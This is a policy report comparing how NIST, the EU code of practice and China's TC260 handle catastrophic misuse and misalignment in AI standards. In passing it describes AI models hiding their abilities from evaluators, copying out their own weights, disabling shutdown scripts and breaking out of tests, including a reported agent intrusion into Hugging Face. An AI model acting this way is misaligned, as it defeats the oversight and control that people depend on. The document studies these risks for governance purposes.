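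The following month, the administration told NIST in its AI Action Plan to revise its general framework for managing AI risk. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* quotes the instruction to remove references to "misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The administration thus dropped social harms from NIST's work on AI risk but kept weapons and cyberattacks.

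NIST's mandate still covers false statements that mislead intelligence analysts, even though the Action Plan called for removing mentions of misinformation from the general risk framework. One of the consortium's 2026 task groups studies misinformation with IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, so that analysts can rely on language models.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Writing for an advocacy group, MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the new centre as a continuation of the institute's core mission under another name. Carvao (2025) saw a move from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competition. MacKenzie is closer to the truth on chemical and biological weapons, because a government taskforce that tests models for national-security risks survived the change and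 has continued to expand, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Carvao is right about fairness and the centre's wider purpose. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed the centre's focus areas as AI adoption in the United States, support for American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment and the protection of US AI from adversaries.

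These changes are difficult to explain by the consortium's membership. RAND, METR, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety were still members in October 2026, as were Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the main thing that had changed was the government.

### The present mandate

In May 2026 NIST removed "safety" from the consortium's name as well, and announced that the group would focus on measurement, innovation and adoption. One of its six task groups, on chemical and biological security, is restarting after a break, and NIST expected the consortium's work to resume in earnest in August.

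The centre has since been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, so the centre's work isn't limited to machines that surpass people. According to NIST, the centre helps write voluntary guidelines and standards, compares US systems with those of adversaries, and evaluates AI abilities that may threaten national security. It is also industry's main government contact for testing AI.

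Developers take part in the tests voluntarily. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (June 2026) reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing before and after a model's release. The government had also renegotiated earlier agreements to match Lutnick's instructions. A developer that objects to the centre's choice of threats could presumably refuse to renew its agreement, so the centre has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it examines.

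The word "demonstrable" in the mandate favours threats that a laboratory can already measure. Suppose researchers ask 100 people to plan a harmless experiment that requires the same skills as making a dangerous virus, and let half of them use an AI model. If 20 of those 50 succeed, compared with 10 of the 50 who work without it, the model has raised the success rate from 20% to 40%, and the researchers have measured this uplift without anyone building a weapon.

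Misalignment is harder to demonstrate in this way, because a model may recognise that it is being tested. But after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it is difficult to call the threat hypothetical. CAISSI has since published key practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during training and evaluation, when a developer might first notice such behaviour.

The centre's mandate could change again. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that on 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would put the centre into law, but put off changes to the funding. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had signed the 2023 letter to NIST, which supports the reading of it as a demand for better science rather than an attack on the institute. A law would make the centre harder to abolish, but a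 future commerce secretary could still change its priorities wherever the law left room.

The White House is also considering a larger role for companies. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reported in October that the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. If that organisation wrote the standards that matter most in practice, companies could choose which threats the standards cover, and NIST's open comment periods would have less influence.

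### Four kinds of security document

NIST's publications on AI security differ in the harm they address, and the differences don't follow the change of government very neatly.

| Document | Issued or written by | Main concern | Catastrophic misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 100-2, 2025 edition | NIST staff and outside co-authors | Attacks on models | Possible result of an attack | Not a category |
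| AI 800-1, second draft, 2025 | US AI Safety Institute | People who misuse powerful models | Main subject | Not the subject |
| Control overlays, proposed in 2025 | NIST | Attacks on an organisation's AI | Not the subject | Not the subject |
| Request on AI agents, 2026 | CAISI | Security of agents | Not the subject | Named as a risk |

AI 100-2, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, gives engineers a common vocabulary for attacks. Its lead author, Apostol Vassilev, works for NIST. His co-authors on the March 2025 edition came from Northeastern University, the US and UK government institutes for AI safety and security, and Robust Intelligence, an AI security company that Cisco had bought. Two of the six authors worked for a vendor, but the title page lists all six and their employers, so the document's authorship is easier to check than that of an ISO or ETSI standard.

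The taxonomy sorts attacks partly by the attacker's goal, such as making a system unavailable, corrupting its results or extracting private data. For generative models it adds "misuse enablement", which means getting around the limits that the owner has placed on a model's use. Tricking a model into helping with a nerve agent would fit this category, so the taxonomy covers more than the owner's losses. It doesn't cover misalignment because every category assumes an attacker, which is a reasonable limit for a document about attacks.

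AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, dealt with catastrophic risk much more directly. It advised developers to anticipate how people might misuse a model, measure the risk before release and protect the model from theft. The institute published a first draft in July 2024. The second draft, published on 15 January 2025, had appendices on chemical and biological weapons and on cyberattacks.

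Even this document left out misalignment, although critics accused the people who produced it of favouring remote catastrophes. The mandate might have allowed its inclusion, since Biden's order defined the models in question partly by their potential to evade human control through deception. But the draft's title limits it to misuse by people, and the institute could have planned to cover loss of control elsewhere.

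Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, five days after the second draft came out, and no final version seems to have followed. The new draft on uplift may be a partial successor, since it covers part of the same subject and has a similar number. If so, it keeps one element of the old draft: how to measure whether a model makes an attacker more capable. Of the old draft's elements, this one best suits a mandate about demonstrable risks. A developer would still need advice on what to do with a model that fails the test.

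NIST's control overlays adapt its large catalogue of security controls, which federal agencies have to use, to particular technologies. In August 2025 NIST proposed overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, multiple agents working together, and AI development. Their connection to the catalogue could give them more force than AI 800-1 would have had. The overlays focus on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of an organisation's systems, so they would do little for people outside the organisation who are harmed by its AI. Access limits and logs for agents could still stop some misaligned actions, as OWASP's advice on excessive agency does.

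In January 2026 CAISI, which had recently removed "safety" from its name, asked the public how to secure AI agents against prompt injection and poisoned models. It also asked about models that harm security without any hostile input, for example because they exploit a flaw in their instructions or pursue misaligned objectives. The request mentions misalignment more clearly than any of the ISO, European or ETSI texts compared earlier.

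CAISI counted harm from misaligned agents as a security problem, though MOSAIC's planned definition of security might exclude it. But CAISI did so in a request for information, a set of questions that companies can ignore. In February NIST began a wider initiative on standards for agents, and one of its main aims is for industry to lead their development. Companies may therefore strongly influence whether the question about misaligned objectives leads to a requirement.

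### Zero drafts as a way to widen participation

NIST's most direct attempt to bring more people into formal standards work is the zero drafts project, which it started in 2025. A zero draft is a preliminary version of a standard that NIST prepares with outside help and then submits to a private standards body. NIST wants each draft to be as thorough as possible before the formal process begins. The first topics were testing AI systems and documenting models and datasets.

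In ISO and JTC 21, companies often have the advantage of supplying the first text. A zero draft could give that advantage to NIST, a public agency, after it has considered comments from people who can't afford to join a committee. A group like METR could suggest that testing include situations in which a model has a reason to hide what it is doing. It would have to persuade NIST's staff, but it wouldn't need to attend committee meetings for years.

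The advantage may not last. A standards body could reject the draft, or accept it and let members rewrite it under their usual rules, in which case those who commented for free may have no way to follow the changes. Critics abroad might also reasonably object that the project gives the US government more influence over international standards, especially since the consortium's aims now include promoting American AI.

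No zero draft appears to have become a published standard so far. NIST published an outline of the testing standard for comment in July 2025. Ten months later it announced a task group to develop the zero draft and said that submission to a standards body was still to come.

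## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models

Companies that follow the EU's code of practice must assess whether their models could escape human control or help people build weapons of mass destruction. Developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can follow the code to meet their duties under the AI Act. It therefore serves the same purpose as a standard, but no standards committee wrote it. Thirteen experts, appointed by the European Commission as chairs and vice-chairs, drafted it between September 2024 and July 2025.

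The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The chairs wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

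Signing the code is voluntary and gives less legal protection than following a harmonised standard. A signatory can use the code to demonstrate compliance with the law, but following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

### Who wrote, discussed and signed the code

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, chose the chairs and vice-chairs from applicants. It looked for expertise and independence from the model providers. Nine of the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs worked on safety and security, and they are named on the title page of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Matthias Samwald, a professor at the Medical University of Vienna, chaired the group on risk assessment. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has warned for years about loss of control, chaired the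 group on technical safeguards. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on governance. Each group had two vice-chairs.

Euronews (2025) reported in April that about 1,000 participants could comment through plenaries and workshops. They included companies, academics, authors' groups and campaigners. A plenary of that size leaves little time for discussion, since giving everyone one minute would take almost 17 hours. Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages".

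The Commission hired consultancies to support the drafting. In June, Euronews (2025) reported that the same two groups were complaining to the European Ombudsman about conflicts of interest at these firms. The firms could affect how the drafters organise and summarise comments, but the complaint alone doesn't show that any of them changed the text.

Outsiders can still examine the code more easily than the work of JTC 21, which doesn't publish its experts' names. Anyone can read the code for free and look up its authors.

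Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and a number of smaller companies signed the code in the summer of 2025. Meta refused. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which lists catastrophic risks. It called the copyright rules, which cover training data, an overreach.

### The risks and how signatories assess them

Every signatory must assess four "specified" risks:

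| Risk | What the code covers | Main source of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Enabling attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons much easier to develop or use | People using the model |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | The model itself |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure | People using the model |
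| Harmful manipulation | Enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers | People using the model, or the model itself |

The code's description of loss of control lists misalignment with human intent or values as a possible cause, along with deception, power-seeking and resistance to changes in the model's goals. This is far more explicit than the agreed scope of JTC 21's oversight standard.

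Signatories must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch responsible AI organisation, points out that signatories must write scenarios for every systemic risk they identify, including those outside the main four.

The assessment has four steps. A company identifies the risks, analyses each one, decides whether it is acceptable and, if not, adds safeguards and starts again. It must finish before putting the model on the market, and must send the AI Office a report explaining its decision.

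Suppose a developer has trained a model that can write and run code on the company's servers. To assess the risk of loss of control, its staff might write a scenario in which the model copies itself to an outside computer. They would test whether the model can do this and whether it tends to try, then compare the results with risk tiers the company had set in advance. The lowest tier might cover models that fail even with help, and the highest those that succeed despite active monitoring. If the new model reached a tier the company considered unacceptable, the company would have to restrict or withhold it, improve the safeguards and repeat the assessment.

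The tests must account for the possibility that a model hides its abilities. Samwald and colleagues' definition of deception includes a model detecting an evaluation and deliberately doing badly. Signatories must use state-of-the-art methods to reduce this risk and normally also have independent outside evaluators test the model.

One of the code's recitals also applies the precautionary principle to risks that the available data can't yet fully measure. Signatories should take account of trends in model development and shouldn't ignore a threat just because the evidence for it is thin. The US centre's focus on "demonstrable" risks could lead it to ignore such threats.

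The weakest part of this process is that each company sets its own tiers and decides what level of risk is acceptable. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to set lenient limits. It must justify them to the AI Office, and the code uses the Act's definition of risk rather than ISO's. But two companies could test equally dangerous models and reach different decisions without either breaking the code.

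### The security goal and RAND's five levels

The chapter also requires companies to protect their models from theft. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run it without the developer's filters or monitoring, so theft could defeat the safeguards against weapons and cyberattacks.

Each signatory must set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to keep out. The goal must cover at least insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state. The code describes such a group as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. They have major hacking infrastructure but no existing access to the company.

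That description closely follows one in *Securing AI Model Weights* by RAND (2024), the research organisation whose influence on US policy had already caused a dispute. RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights and proposed five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger attacker:

| Level | Whom it should keep out | Rough resources for one attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
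| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million, or an employee with access |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

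These figures describe the strongest attacker in each group, so they don't mean that every company at SL3 needs to spend $1 million. RAND matched each level with security measures, such as limits on who can access the weights. It required two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

The code's minimum is close to RAND's SL3, which isn't designed to stop foreign intelligence agencies. RAND estimated that the leading countries can each carry out more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop. Signatories must also consider "other expected threat actors", so a company with a very dangerous model may need to plan for states, though the code doesn't name states. One possible reason is the difficulty of defending against them. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable, and the experts it interviewed disagreed about what SL4 would require.

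The code's threat model is broader than RAND's in one respect. RAND's insiders are people, such as disgruntled employees or senior researchers. Samwald and colleagues also count AI models and systems as insiders, such as a model that copies out its own weights. Some of the same defences work against both, including alerts when a person or model copies weights to an unmanaged device. The code therefore covers misalignment in its security rules as well as among its risks, whereas the assumed attacker in the EU's cybersecurity draft is a malicious third party.

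A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. The exemption makes sense for misuse, because a criminal would have little reason to steal the weaker model. It is less convincing for the risk that a model might copy itself, because a stronger model elsewhere doesn't make the weaker one safe.

The code cites RAND's report as an example of guidance that companies can compare themselves with, but doesn't make the report's levels compulsory. RAND wrote that the levels were "not meant to be used as a standard", but others have since used them as one. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) turns the highest level into requirements for AI data centres. RAND has also extended the approach to techniques and design knowledge that people can carry in their heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues,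 2026) proposes five similar levels for protecting these secrets, but leaves companies to decide which ones need protection.

### Which risks changed between drafts

The first draft, published in November 2024, had six categories of systemic risk. By the third, in March 2025, the compulsory list had shrunk to four:

| Risk | First draft | Third draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, cyber offence and loss of control | Three separate categories | Compulsory | Compulsory |
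| Persuasion and manipulation | Own category, including disinformation | Compulsory, as harmful manipulation | Compulsory |
| Automated AI research | Own category | A possible source of risk | A possible source of risk |
| Large-scale discrimination | Own category | Optional | Companies must consider it when looking for further risks |

Automated AI research no longer has its own category, but the final description of loss of control includes models that create or improve other models on their own. The treatment of discrimination changed more. Under the third draft, a company could have chosen not to consider discrimination, but it would still have had to assess the risk that a model might seek power.

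In their introduction to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs credited "feedback received from stakeholders" for their revisions but did not say who had asked for what, so most changes are hard to connect with a particular company or campaigner. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025) quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The quotation shows pressure to narrow the code, but not that Meta asked for the assessment of discrimination risks to become optional.

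The chairs also had a legal reason for the change. Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. Discrimination fits that definition less easily than help with a biological weapon does, since even a simple hiring program can reject applicants because of their names. But a very capable model used by thousands of employers could spread the same bias much further, which makes it harder to justify excluding discrimination altogether.

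Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act asked for fundamental rights to be restored. They objected that the third draft made voluntary what legislators had meant to be compulsory. One of them, Brando Benifei, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that they had secured important provisions on fundamental rights in the final version. That version includes risks to those rights among the five types that companies must consider when identifying risks, but it does not restore discrimination to the list of risks that every company must assess.

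### Whether model providers weakened the code

Benifei also said that providers had "obtained important concessions". He had helped write the law and supported the final code, so his remark carries more weight than the campaigners' general complaint. The European Writers' Council, an authors' federation that took part in the drafting, also considered the procedure flawed and favourable to industry (*EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures*, 2025), though its main concern was copyright. The US government added to the pressure by writing to the Commission to oppose the code.

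The final text gives companies a lot of discretion. It lists most technical safeguards only as examples. A company can skip outside testing if the model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe, or if it searches early for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The company has to publish summaries of its reports only if this is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk.

Some of this flexibility is sensible. Methods for testing AI change quickly, so a rule that named one could soon require companies to use an obsolete test. Providers also know which safeguards they can build, and a voluntary code that none signed would have had little effect. Meta's complaint about overreach evidently did not persuade the chairs to write a code that Meta would accept.

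The companies probably made some duties easier to meet, but they did not keep misalignment or catastrophic misuse out of the code, which most of the leading developers signed.

### Whether safety researchers put speculative risks first

The other criticism is that a small group of people worried about AI catastrophes used the code to promote their own concerns. Several of the nine people who drafted the chapter had already worked on catastrophic risk. One vice-chair, Markus Anderljung, came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which also belongs to NIST's consortium. The third draft's treatment of discrimination makes the criticism more plausible, because biased systems already harm people, while the worst losses of control have not happened.

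But a recital of the AI Act had already named unintended problems of control relating to "alignment with human intent", along with weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and harmful bias and discrimination. That mandate explains why the chairs included misalignment, but not why they gave discrimination a lower place.

The four compulsory risks also resemble those in OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework, which tracked cyberattacks, weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. Several developers had similar policies before the drafting began, which gave them the usual advantage of having a first text ready. OpenAI later removed persuasion from its framework, but the code kept manipulation, so the chairs were not simply following the company. The list may have seemed natural to both safety researchers and leading developers, and neither group works mainly on discrimination.

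The Act's rules for high-risk systems protect against discrimination in uses such as hiring. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed these rules to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Until then, the division of labour between the code and the high-risk rules leaves a gap in protection for the people whom the hiring rules should protect.

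### Who pays the safety organisations

Several organisations that work on catastrophic risk, including The Future Society and SaferAI, took part in drafting the code or commented on it. A few philanthropic funders support much of this field. Gardhouse and colleagues, two of whom work at The Future Society, received funding from Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Israel Science Foundation. Coefficient Giving has also been a major funder of the Centre for the Governance of AI. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI, with donations from Coefficient Giving, the Future of Life Institute and others.

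As at NIST, whoever pays the experts can influence which threats get expert advice. A grant does not make a researcher's argument wrong, and these funders don't sell filters or scanners. However, Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was an early investor in the model provider Anthropic, and Coefficient Giving's Dustin Moskovitz also held a stake in the company.

Those investments could give the donors a financial interest in rules that suit Anthropic. The donors could also want strict rules because they fear what the company and its competitors are building. The chapter imposes the same duties on Anthropic's rivals, so it does not obviously help the company, though large developers can meet those duties more easily than a newcomer can.

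RAND is less open about who funded its report on model weights, crediting "gifts from RAND supporters" without naming them. It thanks Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving who later joined Anthropic, among the people who helped with editing, reviewing and strategy. Fourteen of the 32 experts RAND interviewed worked for frontier AI companies, so industry helped shape these security levels too.

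One of the report's authors, Dan Lahav, also has a commercial interest similar to that of OWASP's sponsors. He is chief executive of the security company Irregular, as its *Securing AI Model Weights* notes. Irregular tests advanced models, and the code creates demand for outside testing. This doesn't make the levels unreliable, but readers should know about it.

### Enforcement and possible replacement by a standard

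The duties of model providers began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, order changes, and restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models on the market before August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

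Meta refused to sign the code but must still comply with the Act, so it has to find another way to show that it assesses and reduces systemic risks. Signatories can expect the Commission to focus on whether they follow the code, which makes supervision more predictable.

The AI Office needs enough experts to challenge the risk limits that companies set for themselves. In July 2025 the chairs supported a proposal to expand its safety unit to 100 staff, and complained that nobody there had the job of watching for new developments. Gardhouse and colleagues also warn that supervising AI agents takes costly expertise that governments struggle to obtain. Without that expertise, the Office might receive detailed reports on loss of control but be unable to judge whether the tests were any good.

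The Act lets providers rely on the code until a harmonised standard is available. Following that standard would give them a presumption of conformity. The Commission would first have to request the standard, because its existing request to JTC 21 covers high-risk systems. CEN and CENELEC would most likely receive the new request, and the code's chairs would have no vote there unless a national body appointed them to its delegation.

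The chairs hoped that their chapter would become a starting point for global standards, and a committee could save years by using it as a first draft. The committee could also turn requirements into recommendations or remove loss of control from the list of risks. The Commission could prevent that removal by naming the four risks in its request. The drafters would then have to cover loss of control, just as the cybersecurity standard had to cover data poisoning.

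## China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260

National Technical Committee 260 (TC260) writes many of China's technical standards for AI. Companies help draft them, as in Europe and the United States, but the state has much more say over what the standards are for.

TC260 formally belongs to the Standardization Administration of China, which issues national standards with the State Administration for Market Regulation. In practice, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of the internet, data and AI, directs the committee's AI work. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, place TC260 under the CAC and call the committee the country's most influential AI standards body. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC keeps its influence over AI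 policy through the committee's yearly guidance. Chinese companies such as Huawei also sit on European and international committees, and Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) gives the government's count of the international AI standards whose development China leads.

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. A Chinese cybersecurity committee can therefore write about stolen data, offensive chatbots and models that escape human control, all within its field. MOSAIC's members still have to agree on where security ends and safety begins, but TC260 can't easily cite that boundary as a reason to omit misalignment.

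### The 41 organisations behind one standard

GB/T 45654, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), sets basic requirements for services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. It took effect on 1 November 2025. The preface lists 41 drafting organisations:

| Type | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 23 | Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei Cloud |
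| Universities | 8 | Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan |
| Government institutes and centres | 6 | China Electronics Standardization Institute, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security |
| State laboratories and Academy of Sciences institutes | 4 | Zhongguancun Laboratory, Institute of Automation |

Companies make up 56% of the list, close to the 55% share of corporations and consultancies in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample of JTC 21. The mix of companies differs from the one behind the OWASP lists. At least ten develop their own language models, while only about five mainly sell security. The developers have to follow the standard, so they have more reason to keep its requirements light than to add threats.

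The first two names on the list are the standardization institute and CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre. Chinese standards usually put the lead drafter first, so a public body probably led the drafting. The preface also names 84 individual drafters, though not their employers, which is still more than JTC 21 publishes. The preface lists no trade union, consumer group or independent charity. It doesn't mention funding, but the institutes and companies presumably paid their own staff.

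### What the generative AI standard tests

An appendix to GB/T 45654 lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers content that violates "socialist core values", and its first entry is incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, violations of people's rights, and wrong or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine. None of the 31 entries mentions weapons or loss of control. An examiner could count instructions for a nerve agent as content that endangers national security, but the list doesn't explicitly require companies to check for them.

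The appendix is only "for reference", but the main text requires at least 90% of a model's sampled outputs to contain none of the appendix's 31 risks. The recommended method uses a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups and 20 for each of the others. Companies should also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it weekly. Another 500 questions, on subjects such as China's political system and history, test whether the model refuses too often.

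A 90% pass mark would work badly for catastrophic risk. Suppose TC260 added biological weapons as a 32nd risk, with 50 questions out of 2,000. A model that answered all 50 fully and accurately would fail only 2.5% of the test and could still pass. The pass mark makes some sense for insults, because ten insults do roughly ten times the harm of one, but a single good answer about a pathogen might be enough for an attacker.

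The standard also requires providers to monitor inputs for injection attacks, data theft and adversarial attacks, and to check their models regularly for backdoors. ETSI and the OWASP AI Exchange cover much the same threats.

The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, which companies can in principle ignore. But the standard supports the filing and registration of services that can shape public opinion, and regulators can use it as a reference, so a company that wants to register a chatbot has good reason to follow it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the State Administration for Market Regulation's text, questions how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they release models.

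China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) criticizes Chinese standards written in the name of AI safety for enforcing the Party's control of information. This is a fair description of much of the first group of risks in GB/T 45654, but less so of the rest of the standard, which also protects personal data and suggests that users should need no more than four clicks to keep their input out of training.

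### Severe risks in the AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260's broader text is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which it has published every September since 2024. The first version already included "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future", according to DLA Piper's *China releases AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024). That version sorted risks into categories but did not grade them by severity.

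MLex's *China updates AI safety framework to refine risk controls* (2025) reported that CNCERT led the work on version 2.0 under the CAC's guidance. This version warned of losing control over "knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons" and said that terrorists might obtain such knowledge through AI. It also called for a human control system at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. Sheehan and Singer found that the contributors included Alibaba, Huawei, and leading laboratories and universities.

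TC260 released the current version, 3.0, on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 organised two CAC-linked bodies, other research institutes and companies to write it, again under the CAC's guidance. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is much more explicit about misalignment. It warns that a model pursuing a task may take permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its abilities or refuse a user's commands. It mentions models that disabled shutdown scripts, and one that broke out of a test and into real outside systems to improve its score, which sounds very much like the Hugging Face break-in. The preface also raises the question of whether AI that improves itself could develop faster than people can predict or control.

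The table sets the framework's severe risks beside the nearest requirements in GB/T 45654.

| Risk | What the framework says | Nearest requirement in GB/T 45654 |
|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons | Keep sensitive weapons data out of training (2.0) | Filter illegal content from training data, refuse obviously extreme questions |
| Loss of control | Use circuit breakers and "one-click control" in extreme situations (2.0) | Have emergency management measures for the model |
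| Deceiving evaluators or refusing commands | Named as a risk (3.0) | Monitor and evaluate the model regularly |
| Agents that start cyberattacks on their own | Named as a risk (3.0) | None |

The right-hand column lists duties that a regulator can check when a company registers a service, while the middle column lists advice. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar quoted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), called version 3.0 a non-mandatory benchmark that regulators may follow.

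The framework's threat model also reflects the state's interests. TC260 lists export controls by "individual countries" as a supply-chain risk because they can cut off access to chips and software. Chinese AI companies would probably want this risk listed too.

### What the case says about company influence

Having companies among the drafters does not by itself keep severe risks out of a text. Alibaba and Huawei contributed to version 2.0 of the framework, which names such risks. Both also appear, through their cloud businesses, on the drafting list of GB/T 45654, and CNCERT worked on both texts. The two texts therefore differ much more in the threats they cover than in the kinds of people who wrote them.

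Their purposes explain the difference better. GB/T 45654 supports the registration of services that could sway public opinion, so it concentrates on the content those services give the public, whereas the framework surveys the risks of AI in general. GB/T 45654 also came out in April 2025, five months before version 2.0 of the framework, but TC260 had already named uncontrollable AI as a risk by then.

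At least one drafter of GB/T 45654 may have taken loss of control seriously. China Daily (2025) quoted Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, who praised version 2.0's aim of keeping AI under human control as a "major leap". The list of drafters for GB/T 45654 includes a Wang Yingchun, who may be the same person, but there is no record of whether he proposed anything about loss of control.

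TC260's work is good evidence that a government can get severe risks into a document that companies help to write. The EU did something similar when legislators named control problems in the AI Act before the code of practice existed. Neither example shows that companies would have added these risks on their own. A Chinese developer that wanted to remove loss of control from the framework would have to argue with the agency that approves its products, and might well keep quiet, whereas OWASP's sponsors face no such agency.

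### Whether the framework leads to requirements

The main objection to treating the framework as evidence is that naming a risk requires very little of developers, who can agree that AI should stay under human control and then change nothing in their products. A requirement to delay a release until the model passes a test for loss of control would cost them money, and they might fight it much harder. The lack of open resistance to the framework may only mean that it required little of them.

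Some of the framework's purpose may also be diplomatic. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) says it aims to promote consensus among governments and international organisations, and TC260 has published English translations. Sheehan and Singer considered this possibility but concluded that the main audience is domestic. The CAC released version 2.0 at a Chinese cybersecurity event instead of waiting for the UN meetings the following week. The first version had already led to work on standards, with TC260 drafting a plan for them within four months, and rules on labelling AI-generated content have since taken effect. Ten days after version 2.0 appeared, the committee invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks.

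But less severe risks have moved fastest from plan to requirement. On 22 September 2025, a week after version 2.0, TC260 published a guide to responding to AI emergencies. The guide did not explicitly address frontier risks, the severe dangers associated with the most advanced models, according to *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter by the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI. Concordia AI also noted that a revision of the Cybersecurity Law created no new binding obligations for AI developers.

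Thin evidence is a weak reason for leaving weapons out. "Harming the national image" is at least as hard to define as help with a nerve agent, yet GB/T 45654 includes it and recommends testing for it. TC260 could write 50 questions about chemical weapons in the same way, though it would need a much stricter pass mark. Loss of control is harder to test, according to version 3.0. Testing also lags in simpler areas. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC centre, admitted that China still lacked regular professional testing of safety guardrails, poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components.

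Better tests may come from outside the committee. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reported that a major state-backed testing institution had extended its safety benchmark to frontier risks. However, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) described a state-led benchmark that addressed problems more familiar to ordinary companies, such as data leaks and hallucinations. A benchmark also doesn't require anyone to withhold a model that does badly.

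TC260 set up a working group on AI safety in 2026 and made agent safety one of six priorities for its AI safety standards that year. A report discussed in Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* proposes eight standards for agents and prioritises six of them for the next one to two years. The first will probably be a general security framework. The report deals mostly with data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems, all of which cost an agent's owner money. But it also proposes "behavioral scope and autonomy constraints" and "system intervention mechanisms", which would help against a misaligned agent.

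These are still proposals. No TC260 standard or draft from 2026 appears to require a developer to test whether its model can help build weapons or escape human control. The government may not have decided how far to go. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* thought that AI safety had risen on Beijing's agenda but that officials were still undecided about it.

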